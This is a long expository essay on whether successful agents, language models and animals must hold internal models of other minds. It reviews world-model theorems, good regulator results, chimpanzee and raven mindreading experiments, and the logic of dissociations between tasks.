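The robot switches from green to red at seven. Anyone who sees this can work out that Sally's probability of coming is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more rings would narrow the range. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot can choose the worse lamp whenever that lamp is at least half as good as the better one. It could then switch anywhere from six to eight, so a higher failure rate makes the estimate less precise.

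Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, found that simpler choices are enough. Suppose the robot would rather bet on Sally coming three times in a row than on her staying away once, but would rather bet on her staying away once than on her coming four times in a row. If it is choosing optimally, these two choices place the probability that she comes on any one occasion between 0.68 and 0.72.

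### One-step goals and imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues also considered agents that are perfect at goals they can achieve with their very next action but may fail at goals that take longer. They proved that nobody can extract even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. To get Sally into the kitchen right now, the robot only needs to know that ringing works better than shouting, not whether ringing works 70% of the time or 7%.

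Most theory-of-mind tests are more like a series of separate questions than a long plan. A child hears a story, says where Sally will look, and goes on to the next story. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a perfect score on such tests requires a world model, let alone a model of minds. It is more relevant to someone who spends a month persuading a divided committee, where each conversation affects the next.

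Real agents also tend to be good at some long goals and useless at others, so no bound below 1 on their failure rate holds for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour, then extracted the transition probabilities with a simplified version of their procedure. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The estimates were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was no more than 4%.

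This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the agent being good at everything. But 20 states is very few. Two objects in the six places of Sally's kitchen have 36 arrangements, without counting anyone's beliefs about them.

### Hidden states

In the arguments so far, the agent sees the complete state of its environment, but nobody can see the complete state of another person's mind. Richens and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

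Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that see only clues to the state and may act at random. The failure rate must now be below one half, because a robot that chose between the red and green lamps by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as possible, and we could learn nothing about Sally from its choices. The error still falls to zero as the goals get longer, though the bound is looser.

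This seems to be just what the argument about minds needs. We can treat Sally's belief as a hidden part of the environment, and her words and movements as evidence of it. A good enough agent's policy would then encode the probability that telling her about the chocolate changes her belief.

However, Cifuentes points out that the goals are still about the hidden states. The robot has to be good at goals such as "on at least seven of ten occasions, have Sally believe that the chocolate is in the box", even if it can never find out whether it has succeeded. An agent whose goals concern only what it observes can be optimal without knowing the underlying probabilities. In the extreme case, where every state looks the same, the best behaviour doesn't depend on those probabilities at all.

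People mostly judge social skill by visible results, such as whether Sally opens the box. We can check whether she has the intended belief only through what she says and does. So the extension applies to hidden mental states only if we assume a competence that no one can measure directly.

The result also assumes unlimited time. In Cifuentes's proof, the agent needs to think only about its first move and can then wander at random, because it will eventually pass through the right state often enough. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if agents were penalized for being slow.

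### From environments to minds

*Language Models Might Not Understand You* argues that an agent with an accurate world model should in principle have theory of mind, "since other minds exist within the same world". Richens and colleagues also list social cognition among the abilities that a world model supports.

Other people are part of an agent's environment. In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), which deals with deception between artificial agents, the probability of the next state depends on the current state and both agents' actions. But the theorem by Richens and colleagues has only one agent, so its transition probabilities combine Sally's decisions with everything else that affects the outcome. The lamps show that ringing the bell brings her in 70% of the time. That could be because she decides to come 70% of the time and always gets in, or because she always tries to come and the garden door sticks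 30% of the time. The robot could make all the right choices without distinguishing between these explanations.

A more detailed set of states, which recorded whether Sally got up and whether the door opened, would separate these possibilities, but it still would not require the robot to represent her beliefs. One observer might describe the situation by where Sally thinks the chocolate is, and another by where it was when she was last in the room, plus anything people have told her since. If each description determines the other, an observer can translate a complete set of transition probabilities from one into the other without changing any prediction.

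*Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models, describes the same freedom in artificial agents. These agents commonly learn a model of what other agents will do, which could instead be encoded as beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent may not even need an explicit model of the others to have a good policy. This is a mathematical form of behaviour reading, which the animal experiments show is hard to rule out in practice.

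Richens and colleagues' procedure can't determine which description an agent uses, because the person running it chooses the states and defines the goals in terms of them. If those states include beliefs, the procedure returns probabilities about beliefs.

An internal model of other minds also has to represent causes, not just probabilities. Richens and colleagues point out that even a perfect goal-conditioned agent need not know how two variables that change in the same step are causally related. If Sally's belief and the direction of her gaze change together, the agent can plan equally well without knowing whether the belief moves the gaze or the gaze produces the belief.

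Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which reaches a stronger conclusion from a stronger assumption. The earlier theorem shows that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment. Adapting to such changes is arguably closer to what people want from a theory of mind, since going from a kitchen to an office changes the environment more than the goal. But an agent could have a causal model of what people see, hear and do that doesn't represent beliefs.

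The assumption that the probabilities never change also fits people poorly. After the bell has brought Sally in from the garden five times for no reason, she will probably ignore it. The theorem can allow for this only if the environment's state includes whatever she has learned, which brings back the problem of hidden states.

### Information in a policy and structures inside an agent

Even if the extracted model were about beliefs, it would not have to exist as a separate part of the agent. Richens and colleagues' procedure extracts the model from the agent's choices alone, and their theorem holds for any architecture, including a lookup table.

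Their 20-state environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. The proof requires the agent to be good at only about *n* either-or goals for each probability, not at every possible goal. If *n* is 50, that is 100,000 goals. An agent could store the right first move for each goal in a table and otherwise move at random, as in Cifuentes's proof. The procedure would then extract an accurate world model from the agent's choices, even though changing one entry in the table would leave the others unchanged. The table would therefore fail the common-cause test for tacit knowledge.

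Whoever filled in the table must have known the probabilities, just as Block's programmers must have understood conversation. The theorem shows that the information has to be somewhere in the policy. Richens and colleagues describe learning such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, but they say they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. Their procedure also does not test whether an agent treats two routes to the same state alike, which Keyon Vafa and colleagues have devised ways to measure.

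Richens and colleagues also offer a version of the theorem for an agent that is wrong about the world. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal by the standard of its own model, the procedure recovers that model with the same bound on the error. This version would be useful for studying a single false theory of people, like the perceptual access rule. But it assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't show that the agent needs one.

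### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem seems to imply that a successful agent must contain a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that successful control requires making a model, and that the brain must therefore model its environment. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that the paper has been cited over 1,700 times.

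A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or an air traffic controller. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are. Suppose a thermostat responds to the same cold room sometimes with the heater and sometimes with the fan, with different results. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the action whose result is already more common overall. So an optimal regulator never responds to the same state with actions that have different results. Mixing actions that have the same result would not make outcomes less predictable, but it would add needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always responds to a given state of the system with the same action. Conant and Ashby call it a model because each state of the system corresponds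 to an action.

They admitted that other regulators can be equally successful without being models in this sense, but called those regulators unnecessarily complex. The more serious weakness is that the definition of "model" is so loose that, as Richens and colleagues point out, it includes a regulator that takes the same action in every state. The proof also assumes that the regulator already knows the state of the system, whereas the state of another mind has to be inferred. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) finds the theorem of little direct use for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

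Two attempts to repair it lead in opposite directions. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. Success means only that the regulator and its environment stay within some set of acceptable states. The theorem is general because its requirements are so weak. Even a device with a single internal state counts as having one belief that never changes, and the observer chooses which states are acceptable. Virgo and colleagues accept both points and use them to explain how many simple robots perform tasks with no apparent model.

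John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds assumptions under which the regulator must store a model. Suppose an observer watches Sally all morning and learns only in the afternoon which problem to solve. It might be to predict where she will look, to guess what she will tell a friend, or to decide whether she needs a warning. The observer must store as little information from the morning as possible while still making the best possible decision on whichever problem comes up. Suppose also that the problems are varied enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities about Sally's state, at least one problem calls for different decisions. Wentworth showed that the stored information must then be equivalent to the probabilities of Sally's possible states given what the observer saw.

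Of these results, this one comes closest to proving that a reasoner needs an intervening variable. The stored summary combines many cues and informs many decisions. The argument is stronger than the comparison between 11 links and 30 because it explicitly requires the reasoner to store as little as possible.

It is also the condition that real systems are least likely to meet. People forget most of what they see, so they may well have some need for a compact summary. A language model has much less need for one, because it can process the whole story again when the question arrives. The summary also covers only what matters to the possible problems. If they all concern Sally's behaviour, a good description of how she tends to behave might work as well as a description of her beliefs.

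### Competence in patches

People and machines are both unevenly competent. Even adults who understand false beliefs sometimes overlook what another person can't see. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that some unevenness is unavoidable for agents that are less than optimal and choose each action from the current state and the goal alone. For any failure rate below 1, some sufficiently deep goal will make such an agent exceed it. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 95% as well as possible at one step does less than half as well as possible at fourteen such steps in a row.

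Lu and colleagues therefore replaced the single guarantee with many local ones. They test an agent on goals that depend on just one transition, and if its choices fit the true probability, they certify that piece of its world model. For a perfect agent at depth 50, the error is then at most about 0.01. They also showed that, outside the certified pieces, any model consistent with the agent's behaviour must differ from the real environment. The method is hard to apply to social situations because the tester needs to know the true probability in advance, and this is rarely known for events such as Sally forgiving a broken promise.

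This fits social life better than competence at everything does. A salesman may predict very accurately when customers will agree to a price but have no idea how his children will react to a divorce. Certifying his skill with customers would not show whether he can predict his children. Even if he could predict both, separate certificates would not show that he used the same representation for both. Muchovej and colleagues' suggestion that language models may build many narrow models is compatible with what Lu and colleagues proved.

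### What general success requires

The formal arguments still support a claim about information. If an agent reliably carries out long plans involving other people, its choices must encode, with reasonable accuracy, how those people respond to what it does, at least in the situations its plans depend on. This is a substantial requirement, and it excludes an agent that knows nothing about people and succeeds by luck.

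The proofs don't show that the agent must keep this information in one representation that it reuses everywhere, unless it also has to store as little as possible. They also don't show that the information must be about beliefs and desires. An internal model may still be the easiest way for brains or neural networks to become good at dealing with people, and this seems likely for creatures with limited memory and experience. But that is a claim about what such systems tend to learn, so it needs evidence from the systems themselves.

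## Animal experiments: reading minds or reading behaviour

Chimpanzees live in groups, compete for food and have limited memories, so an internal model of other minds would probably be useful to them. They also can't have picked up the right answers from stories or textbooks. Psychologists have tested for decades whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know, and many results since about 2000 have been positive. Researchers now mostly argue about whether a chimpanzee with no notion of seeing or knowing would have done just as well on the tests.

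### Competing for food

A dominant chimpanzee does not let a subordinate take food that the dominant wants. Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and their colleagues in Leipzig used this in an experiment in 2000. They released a dominant and a subordinate into a room from opposite sides, with some of the food placed where only the subordinate could see it. Subordinates went for that food and avoided the food that the dominant could also see.

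In 2001 they tested whether subordinates also keep track of what a dominant has seen earlier. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, describes the set-up. A person put food on the subordinate's side of one of two barriers, and on some trials came back five to ten seconds later and moved it behind the other one. The subordinate always watched. The dominant's door was sometimes open and sometimes closed, and the subordinate could see which. The experimenters then let both animals in, giving the subordinate a head start.

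Subordinates got the food more often, and held back less often, when the dominant's door had been closed or when the dominant had seen the person hide the food but had not seen the person move it. Subordinates also did better when the dominant who had watched was replaced at the last moment by one who hadn't.

Heyes mentions two reasons for caution. Daniel Povinelli's laboratory in Louisiana had difficulty replicating results of this kind. Also, a dominant that knows where the food is will probably run straight to it, which might scare the subordinate off even if the subordinate has no idea what the dominant knows. The Leipzig group later designed a turn-taking game to exclude this possibility, but Heyes thinks their reports contain too little detail to tell whether it did.

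### The logical problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argue in *Chimpanzee minds* that the results, even if sound, are not evidence of mindreading. In their view, a chimpanzee forms abstract categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", learns what usually follows, and acts on that knowledge rather than just by reflex. They claim that an animal with these abilities would do everything that Hare and colleagues observed. The table gives both explanations for the 2001 experiment.

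| What happened | Mindreading explanation | Behaviour-reading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The dominant watched the person hide the food | He saw it, so he knows where it is and will go for it | He was there and facing the food, so he will go for it |
| The person moved the food behind the dominant's back | He didn't see the move, so he doesn't know where the food is now | He wasn't there when the food reached its present place, so he is less likely to go for it |
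| A new dominant replaced the one that had watched | She didn't see the food, so she doesn't know where it is | She wasn't there, so she probably won't go for it |

A subordinate animal that thinks about what the dominant knows has to work it out from where the dominant was and which way he was facing. An animal that only reads behaviour can use the same facts to predict what the dominant will do. So every mindreading explanation has a behaviour-reading alternative that relies on the same cues, which philosophers call the logical problem. Better controls don't solve it, because each new control gives the animal a new cue, and Povinelli and Vonk expected that "control will chase control with no end in sight".

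They also suggested why chimpanzees look so much like mindreaders. Humans and chimpanzees may have inherited the same system for categorising behaviour, and humans may later have evolved a second system that redescribes the behaviour in mental terms. The two species would then behave in much the same way, and humans would automatically see mindreading in both.

Andrews pointed out in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* (2005) that the argument applies to children too, because a child could pass the standard false-belief task with just a rule about where people look. Andrews concluded that we shouldn't demand more of a chimpanzee than of a child. That seems fair, but it doesn't make the results from chimpanzees or children stronger evidence of mind reading.

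### Sober's two-task test

The philosopher Elliott Sober thought that the right experiment could separate the hypotheses, an idea from his 2015 book that he summarises in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018). Suppose we know only how often a stimulus leads to one response. The stimulus might act directly, through a belief about behaviour, or through a belief about behaviour that leads to a belief about a mind. All three chains can produce the same frequencies. With two responses, we can test whether both branch off from one internal state or the stimulus leads to each separately.

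Sober took his two responses from experiments that Alicia Melis, Call and Tomasello published in 2006. In one, a chimpanzee could steal food from a human competitor through a transparent tunnel or an opaque one, and it usually chose the opaque one. In the other, it could use a noisy trapdoor or a quiet one, and it usually chose the quiet one. Behaviour-reading could explain each result on its own. The chimpanzee may have learned one rule, that stealing goes well when it is out of the competitor's line of gaze, and a separate rule that stealing goes well in silence. But the two rules would be unconnected, because an opaque tunnel and a quiet trapdoor have no obvious perceptible feature in common.

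Sober proposed giving the same chimpanzee both tasks in quick succession. If it chooses the opaque tunnel because it is thinking about what the competitor might notice, it will probably still be thinking about this when it reaches the trapdoors. Success on one task should therefore make success on the other more likely, even though the tunnels and trapdoors are the same every time. If the chimpanzee instead has two separate rules, the stimuli should screen off one response from the other, so once we know what the chimpanzee was looking at, knowing which tunnel it chose doesn't help us predict which trapdoor it will choose.

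Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose that on half of the occasions the chimpanzee thinks about what the competitor might notice, and then has a 0.9 chance of choosing correctly on each task. On the other half it doesn't, and it chooses at random, with a 0.5 chance on each. It will pass each task 70% of the time. The chance that it passes both is

½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.53

A chimpanzee might instead have two separate rules and remember to use each one half of the time, independently of the other. It would also pass each task 70% of the time, so neither task alone would distinguish it from the mindreader. But it would pass both only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). In 100 pairs of trials, we should expect roughly these results.

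| Result | One shared variable | Two separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both tasks | 53 | 49 |
| Passes only the tunnel task | 17 | 21 |
| Passes only the trapdoor task | 17 | 21 |
| Fails both tasks | 13 | 9 |

These differences are small. An experimenter would need about 215 pairs of trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level.

The test can also miss a mindreader. If the chimpanzee thinks about the competitor on every trial, it passes each task 90% of the time and both tasks 81% of the time, as it would if the two results were independent. The results correlate only if the shared variable is active on some trials and not on others. Melis's chimpanzees overwhelmingly chose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor, so this could be a real problem, and the test would need harder tasks.

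A correlation could also have causes other than mindreading. A chimpanzee that is alert half the time and drowsy otherwise could produce the same correlation, and so could a mixture of clever and less clever animals. Correlations between human tests raise a similar problem. Experimenters could analyse each animal separately to exclude differences between animals, and add a third, equally hard task without a competitor. If the tunnel and trapdoor results were more closely related to each other than to the results of the third task, alertness would be a poor explanation.

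### A variable that isn't about minds

Andrews made a different objection in *Snipping or Editing?*, her 2016 response to Sober's book. She suggested that a behaviour reader might also have a shared variable, "detection", in the sense that litmus paper detects acid without having a mind. A chimpanzee could remember that it kept its food when it hid behind a rock, and also when it suppressed its usual food call, and could attribute both successes to not having been detected. It would then choose the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor for the same reason, so its choices would be correlated.

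Sober's argument assumes that only a mindreader would connect seeing with hearing. But a mindreader must have learned somehow that seeing and hearing both lead a competitor to notice things. If it learned this from experience, the same experience could teach a behaviour reader that visible thefts and audible thefts both lead to trouble. Behaviour reading, as Povinelli and Vonk describe it, includes a network of statistical relationships between behaviours, so it isn't a set of isolated rules. Sober accepts that his test wouldn't work on a behaviour reader with this kind of unifying concept.

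One reply is that such an animal would already meet Whiten's criterion for mindreading, since it groups different-looking situations under one intervening variable. Derek Penn and Povinelli, among the firmest sceptics, agreed in 2007 that an animal that could do this would meet their definition too. Andrews comes close to this position. She thinks that if an animal's concept of detection picks out the same situations as our concept of noticing, and leads it to expect the same behaviour, then it is a concept of a mental state.

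This is too quick, because an intervening variable needn't be about a mind. But the reply does show that Sober's test is better suited to finding out whether an animal uses a single variable than whether it represents mental states, which is what the test was designed for. A reliable correlation, with alertness ruled out as the cause, would be evidence that the chimpanzee uses one variable instead of two rules. To find out whether that variable stands for a mental state, experimenters would need to see what other information the animal combines it with. For example, a chimpanzee that understood its competitors would worry less about being noticed by one that didn't want the food.

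Some birds may be able to take account of what others want. Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues found that male Eurasian jays could predict which food their mates would prefer, but only if they had seen what the mates had already eaten. The jays didn't have to work out what another bird saw, however, so the experiment doesn't show that they can combine what another bird wants with what it sees.

### Would an animal need a simple model?

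The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck argued in 2015 that Sober hadn't answered the logical problem, but that his ideas about simplicity could be put to better use. Scientists prefer simple models partly because such models tend to predict better. According to The Brains Blog's summary, she argues that a chimpanzee has the same reason to prefer a simple model of other chimpanzees.

The Akaike Information Criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data. It measures the model's fit to the old data by the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to them, then subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. The subtraction is needed because a model with more parameters can always fit the old data at least as well, but some of that fit comes from chance patterns that won't recur. In the earlier comparison between 30 direct links and 11 links through one variable, suppose that an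 animal has to learn the strength of each link. We would then expect the larger model to predict better only if it improves the fit by more than 19 units. An animal that has met a few dozen rivals may not have enough experience to justify the larger model.

This gives some reason to expect shared variables in animals. It gives less reason to think the variables are mental, since an animal that used "detection" would have the same number of parameters. The argument is also about what would be useful, and evolution and learning don't always produce the most useful arrangement.

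### How much the experiments have tested

Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, thinks that the logical problem is an old one in the philosophy of science. Carl Hempel pointed out in 1958 that if a theory connects one observation to another through something unobservable, we can always leave out the unobservable step and connect the observations directly. Physicists could leave out electrons this way, but they don't conclude that there is no evidence for electrons. Halina thinks that psychologists likewise shouldn't conclude that there is no evidence for mindreading.

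On her account, no single experiment can rule out behaviour reading, but a varied collection of them can count against it. Chimpanzees treat a person or rival as unable to see something when the other individual's back is turned, its eyes are closed, or an opaque barrier is in the way. Any one of these results could reflect a rule about backs, eyes or barriers, but in all three situations the other individual can't see.

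Earlier results had suggested the opposite. Povinelli and Timothy Eddy reported in 1996 that chimpanzees begged for food from people who couldn't see them about as readily as from people who could. But their chimpanzees had to choose between two people, which took hundreds of training trials to learn. When Juliane Kaminski, Call and Tomasello presented one person at a time in 2004, chimpanzees were more sensitive to whether that person could see. Halina uses this history to show that mindreading experiments can produce positive or negative results.

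Halina (2015) develops this point in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*. She argues that evidence supports a hypothesis only if it comes from a severe test, one that would probably have gone against the hypothesis if it were false. Suppose you weigh a runner before and after a marathon, and the scale reads 50 kilograms both times. This is good evidence that the runner didn't lose five kilograms. But if the scale only registers changes of a kilogram or more, the readings are no evidence that the runner lost less than half a kilogram, even though they fit that claim.

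Sceptics can fit the behaviour-reading hypothesis to either experimental result. If chimpanzees had ignored what a dominant chimpanzee could see, sceptics would have taken this as support. When chimpanzees took it into account, sceptics proposed a behavioural rule that would produce the same result. Halina compares this to shooting at a board and then drawing the target around the holes. She would take a proposed rule seriously only if there were independent evidence that animals use it.

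Halina is right that a rule invented to fit a result gets no support from that result. But her argument doesn't show that the mindreading hypothesis has passed severe tests against its most plausible rival, that chimpanzees have no concept of seeing and simply track lines of gaze. If that rival were true, most of the food-competition experiments would have had the same results. They were severe tests of whether chimpanzees respond to what others can see, but much weaker tests of how they do it. Halina also sets aside the worry that journals prefer positive results, which matters because her argument is based on how many predictions have succeeded.

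Heyes agrees that sceptics have invented rules too freely, and wants them to draw their alternatives from established findings about memory and attention. For example, adults who have to count the dots in a picture of a room are slower when a human figure in the room faces only some of them. This looked like evidence that people automatically work out what the figure sees. Idalmis Santiesteban, Heyes and colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow and found an equally strong effect. Since an arrow can't see, the figure may simply have directed people's attention to one side. Animal experimenters can use the same kind of control.

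### The goggles test

The best-known attempt to get around the logical problem is to give an animal a cue that it has never seen anyone else respond to. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, built on earlier suggestions to propose a version with goggles. Chimpanzees would first try on two pairs, one see-through and one opaque, without ever seeing anyone else wear them. One pair would have red rims and the other blue, and from a distance only the rims would tell them apart.

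The chimpanzees would also learn a game with two trainers and four containers. One trainer would stay in the room while someone hid food in a container, and the other would leave. Each trainer would then point to a container, and the chimpanzee would get the food if it followed the one who had stayed. Once the chimpanzees had learned this, both trainers would sometimes stay and put on goggles, one red pair and one blue. A chimpanzee that understood seeing should follow the trainer wearing the see-through goggles.

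The experimenters would not reward either choice consistently on these special trials. Heyes insisted on this because of a 1990 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues. They had used a similar game, then tested whether their chimpanzees would choose a trainer with a bag over his head or one without. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees preferred the trainer without the bag. But a later analysis found that they had chosen at random in the first five, so they had probably learned during the test to avoid the trainer with the bag.

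Povinelli and Vonk recommended the same approach to solve the problem they had raised, but with buckets instead of goggles. A chimpanzee would learn that everything goes dark under a red bucket but not under a blue one, and would then meet two people, one wearing each bucket. If it begged from the person in the blue bucket, Povinelli and Vonk would be "highly confident" that it represented that person as seeing.

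Andrews thought they shouldn't be. A chimpanzee with the red bucket on its head can't find its food or avoid bumping into walls. It might learn only that anyone wearing a red bucket can't do things, and so is no use to beg from. She compared this to eating a poisonous berry while alone. You can conclude that the berry would make others sick too, and predict how they would behave, without thinking about minds.

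Vonk replied that the bucket doesn't restrict what a chimpanzee can do. Andrews answered that, if so, even a chimpanzee that understood seeing would have no reason to avoid the person in the red bucket, because it would never have learned that people need to see to hand over food. This answer seems less convincing, because the chimpanzee could have learned elsewhere that seeing matters.

Andrews's own suggestion was to test whether chimpanzees seek explanations for behaviour, instead of whether they predict it. A chimpanzee would get used to a see-through bucket, which experimenters would then secretly swap for an opaque one that looks the same. When a companion puts it on and starts stumbling about, the first chimpanzee might inspect the bucket to find out why. Andrews admits that it might be looking for a physical fault, so this experiment wouldn't settle whether chimpanzees read minds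 either.

The philosopher Robert Lurz raised a harder objection, that an animal might learn from its own experience which goggles are transparent and then apply a rule about whether other animals have a clear line of sight. Heyes replies that nobody has shown that animals have such a concept of transparency without also having some concept of seeing. That is a reasonable argument for running the test, but it does not rule out Lurz's explanation.

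### Apes and the barrier

The first results with chimpanzees were mostly negative. They didn't prefer to beg from someone in a see-through visor, and Vonk and Povinelli found no effect in a pilot study with two or three animals. Chimpanzees again did better in competition. In *The goggles experiment* (2015), Karg, Schmelz and colleagues let chimpanzees learn whether a screen was see-through, and later made it look opaque from where the chimpanzee stood. When the chimpanzees could steal food from a human competitor, they took account of which screen the competitor could see through.

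Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), combined this idea with a false-belief test. They tested 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans). Each ape spent about five minutes in front of a barrier covered in white cloth while a person moved food and other objects behind it, and had a short reminder on the day of the test. The cloth was see-through up close for 24 apes and opaque for the other 23, but the two barriers looked the same from further away.

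All of the apes then watched the same video. A person in an ape costume hid an object in one of two boxes while a man watched. The man went behind the barrier. The costumed character moved the object to the other box, then took it out and left with it. The man came back and reached towards the space between the boxes for six seconds while an eye tracker recorded where the ape looked.

If the apes used their own experience, those that had found the barrier opaque should have expected the man to search the first box. Those that had found it see-through should have had no expectation, because the man would have seen the object disappear.

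Kano and colleagues scored each ape from −1, for looking only at the second box, to +1, for looking only at the first. The opaque group scored higher than the see-through group (p = 0.033). The opaque group also looked at the first box more than chance would predict (p = 0.019), while the see-through group did not (p = 0.42). Some of the apes had seen the same kind of story in an earlier study by the team. Without them, the opaque group averaged 0.52, or about 76% of looking time spent on the first box.

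Both groups watched the same man do the same things, so no simple rule about his behaviour can explain the difference. Andrews's "can't do things" explanation also fits poorly. The apes had no trouble moving about near the barrier, and someone who just couldn't do things behind it would have no reason to search the wrong box afterwards.

But the evidence is thin. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the six seconds, 13 of them in the opaque group. The groups did not differ significantly in which box they looked at first (p = 0.46). The team had expected the first look to be informative too, though other studies of this type have also found total looking time more consistent. Results from the human version of the test are also mixed, and several laboratories failed to replicate the variant that Kano and colleagues used, in which the object moves while the person can't see it.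 The apes' results did agree with the team's earlier findings, including among apes new to that variant.

Kano and colleagues also accept that Lurz's explanation could still be correct. The apes may have learned that the barrier blocks lines of sight, and may expect people to search in the last place to which they had a clear line of sight. But Kano's team cites evidence against this explanation from a later experiment by Lurz and colleagues, in which chimpanzees gestured to people who could see them only in a mirror. Apes that represented registrations, in Butterfill and Apperly's sense, would also pass the test without a full concept of belief.

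Whichever explanation is right, the apes seem to have connected a new cue to an expectation they already had. Nobody had ever taught them to predict a search from a piece of cloth, but what they learned about the cloth changed where they expected a man to look for an object. This is close to what Buckner required, an open-ended ability to learn new cues for the same state. The evidence for a single model would be stronger if the experimenters had also shown that the same few minutes with the cloth changed other responses, such as whether an ape would steal from the man or try to show him something.

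### Ravens and the peephole

A study of ravens did measure more than one response. Ravens hide food and steal from each other's stores, so it matters to them who is watching. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, gave ravens food to hide in a room with a window onto a second room. When the window was open and another raven was watching, the ravens finished hiding each piece sooner and went back less often to improve the hiding place than when the window was closed and they could only hear the other raven.

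The experimenters then opened a peephole two centimetres wide in the window's cover. Each raven learned to look through it, watch a person hide cheese in the second room, and then go in to find it. One of the ten ravens was too frightened of the peepholes to continue. In the test, the other nine hid food with the window closed and one peephole open. The second room was empty, but a hidden loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven.

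The ravens behaved much as they had with the window open. They finished sooner than with everything closed (p = 0.012) and made fewer improvements (p = 0.024). Neither measure differed significantly from the open-window condition, but with nine birds this is weak evidence that they treated the two conditions the same.

No competitor was in the room, so the ravens couldn't have been following anyone's gaze. They had also never seen another raven use a peephole. Their behaviour doesn't look like general nervousness either, because they went back to look at their hiding places as often as before and only avoided touching them. *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (2012) used a computer model to suggest that stress could explain similar behaviour in other members of the crow family. But according to Bugnyar and colleagues, stress should have made the ravens hide more food and return to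 it more often when observed, and the ravens did the opposite.

The training alone may have been enough to make the ravens careful. To get a raven's attention, the person had called its name and shown it cheese through the peephole, so the ravens knew that someone on the other side might be interested in them and in food.

Still, one new cue changed two different responses in the way we would expect if both depended on a shared variable. If the ravens had relied on separate rules, they would have had to learn to hide food quickly when there was a peephole and, independently, to leave the food alone afterwards, but they had no opportunity to learn either before the test.

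The variable may contain little detail. Part of the room was out of sight from each peephole, and a raven that could work out the view should have hidden its food in that part. On average the ravens made 2.78 stores outside the visible area and 1.78 inside it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.297). They may have had a general idea of being watched, which a window or a peephole could equally trigger, without any idea of what the watcher could see from its position.

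## What a dissociation between tasks can show

The ravens' behaviour suggested a shared variable because one new cue changed two responses together. Sceptics about a single internal model look for the reverse, a dissociation, in which someone succeeds on one task but fails on another that researchers thought needed the same ability. For example, a child may correctly predict that Sally will look in the basket but not that she will be surprised to find it empty. If both answers depend on one representation of what Sally believes, we might expect the child to get both right or both wrong.

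Neuropsychologists use the abilities that patients lose after brain damage to work out how a healthy mind is organised, so they have argued about this kind of inference since the 1950s.

### When one task is harder

A dissociation often occurs simply because one task is more demanding than the other. Someone with a damaged knee may be able to walk normally but not run. As Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, this doesn't show that walking makes no use of the knee. In 1988 the psychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which wouldn't lead us to conclude that people have a separate system for rare words. Shallice called this kind of result a resource artefact. Damage leaves the patient with less of some resource, and performance on the more demanding task falls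 first.

The question about Sally's surprise is probably harder than the one about where she will look, because the child has to work out what Sally believes and what she will find, and then compare the two. A child who can only just work out what Sally believes will fail the surprise question, even if she uses a single representation of that belief to answer both questions.

A single dissociation is more informative when a theory implies it can't happen. In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. This view fitted a patient known as HM, who could repeat six digits after brain surgery but couldn't remember new events. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. Shallice first thought this was "theoretically impossible". According to Davies, in *Double Dissociation*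 (2010), the case shifted support towards theories with a second route into long-term memory.

### Patients who fail in opposite ways

HM and KF together form a double dissociation, in which one patient fails the first task and passes the second, while another patient does the opposite. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, thought "conclusive proof" of separate functions required this pattern. It is stronger evidence than a single dissociation, since neither task can be the harder one for everybody. But Davies argues that it still only supports the best available explanation and doesn't prove it.

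Shallice showed that a resource artefact can produce a double dissociation too. This can happen when performance on one task stays high under mild damage and then drops sharply, while performance on the other declines steadily. A patient with mild damage might score 90% on the first task and 70% on the second, and a patient with severe damage might score 20% and 40%. Each patient is better at a different task, but both could have damage to the same system, because the patient with mild damage does better than the other on both tasks. To exclude this explanation, each patient must also do better than the other on one task.

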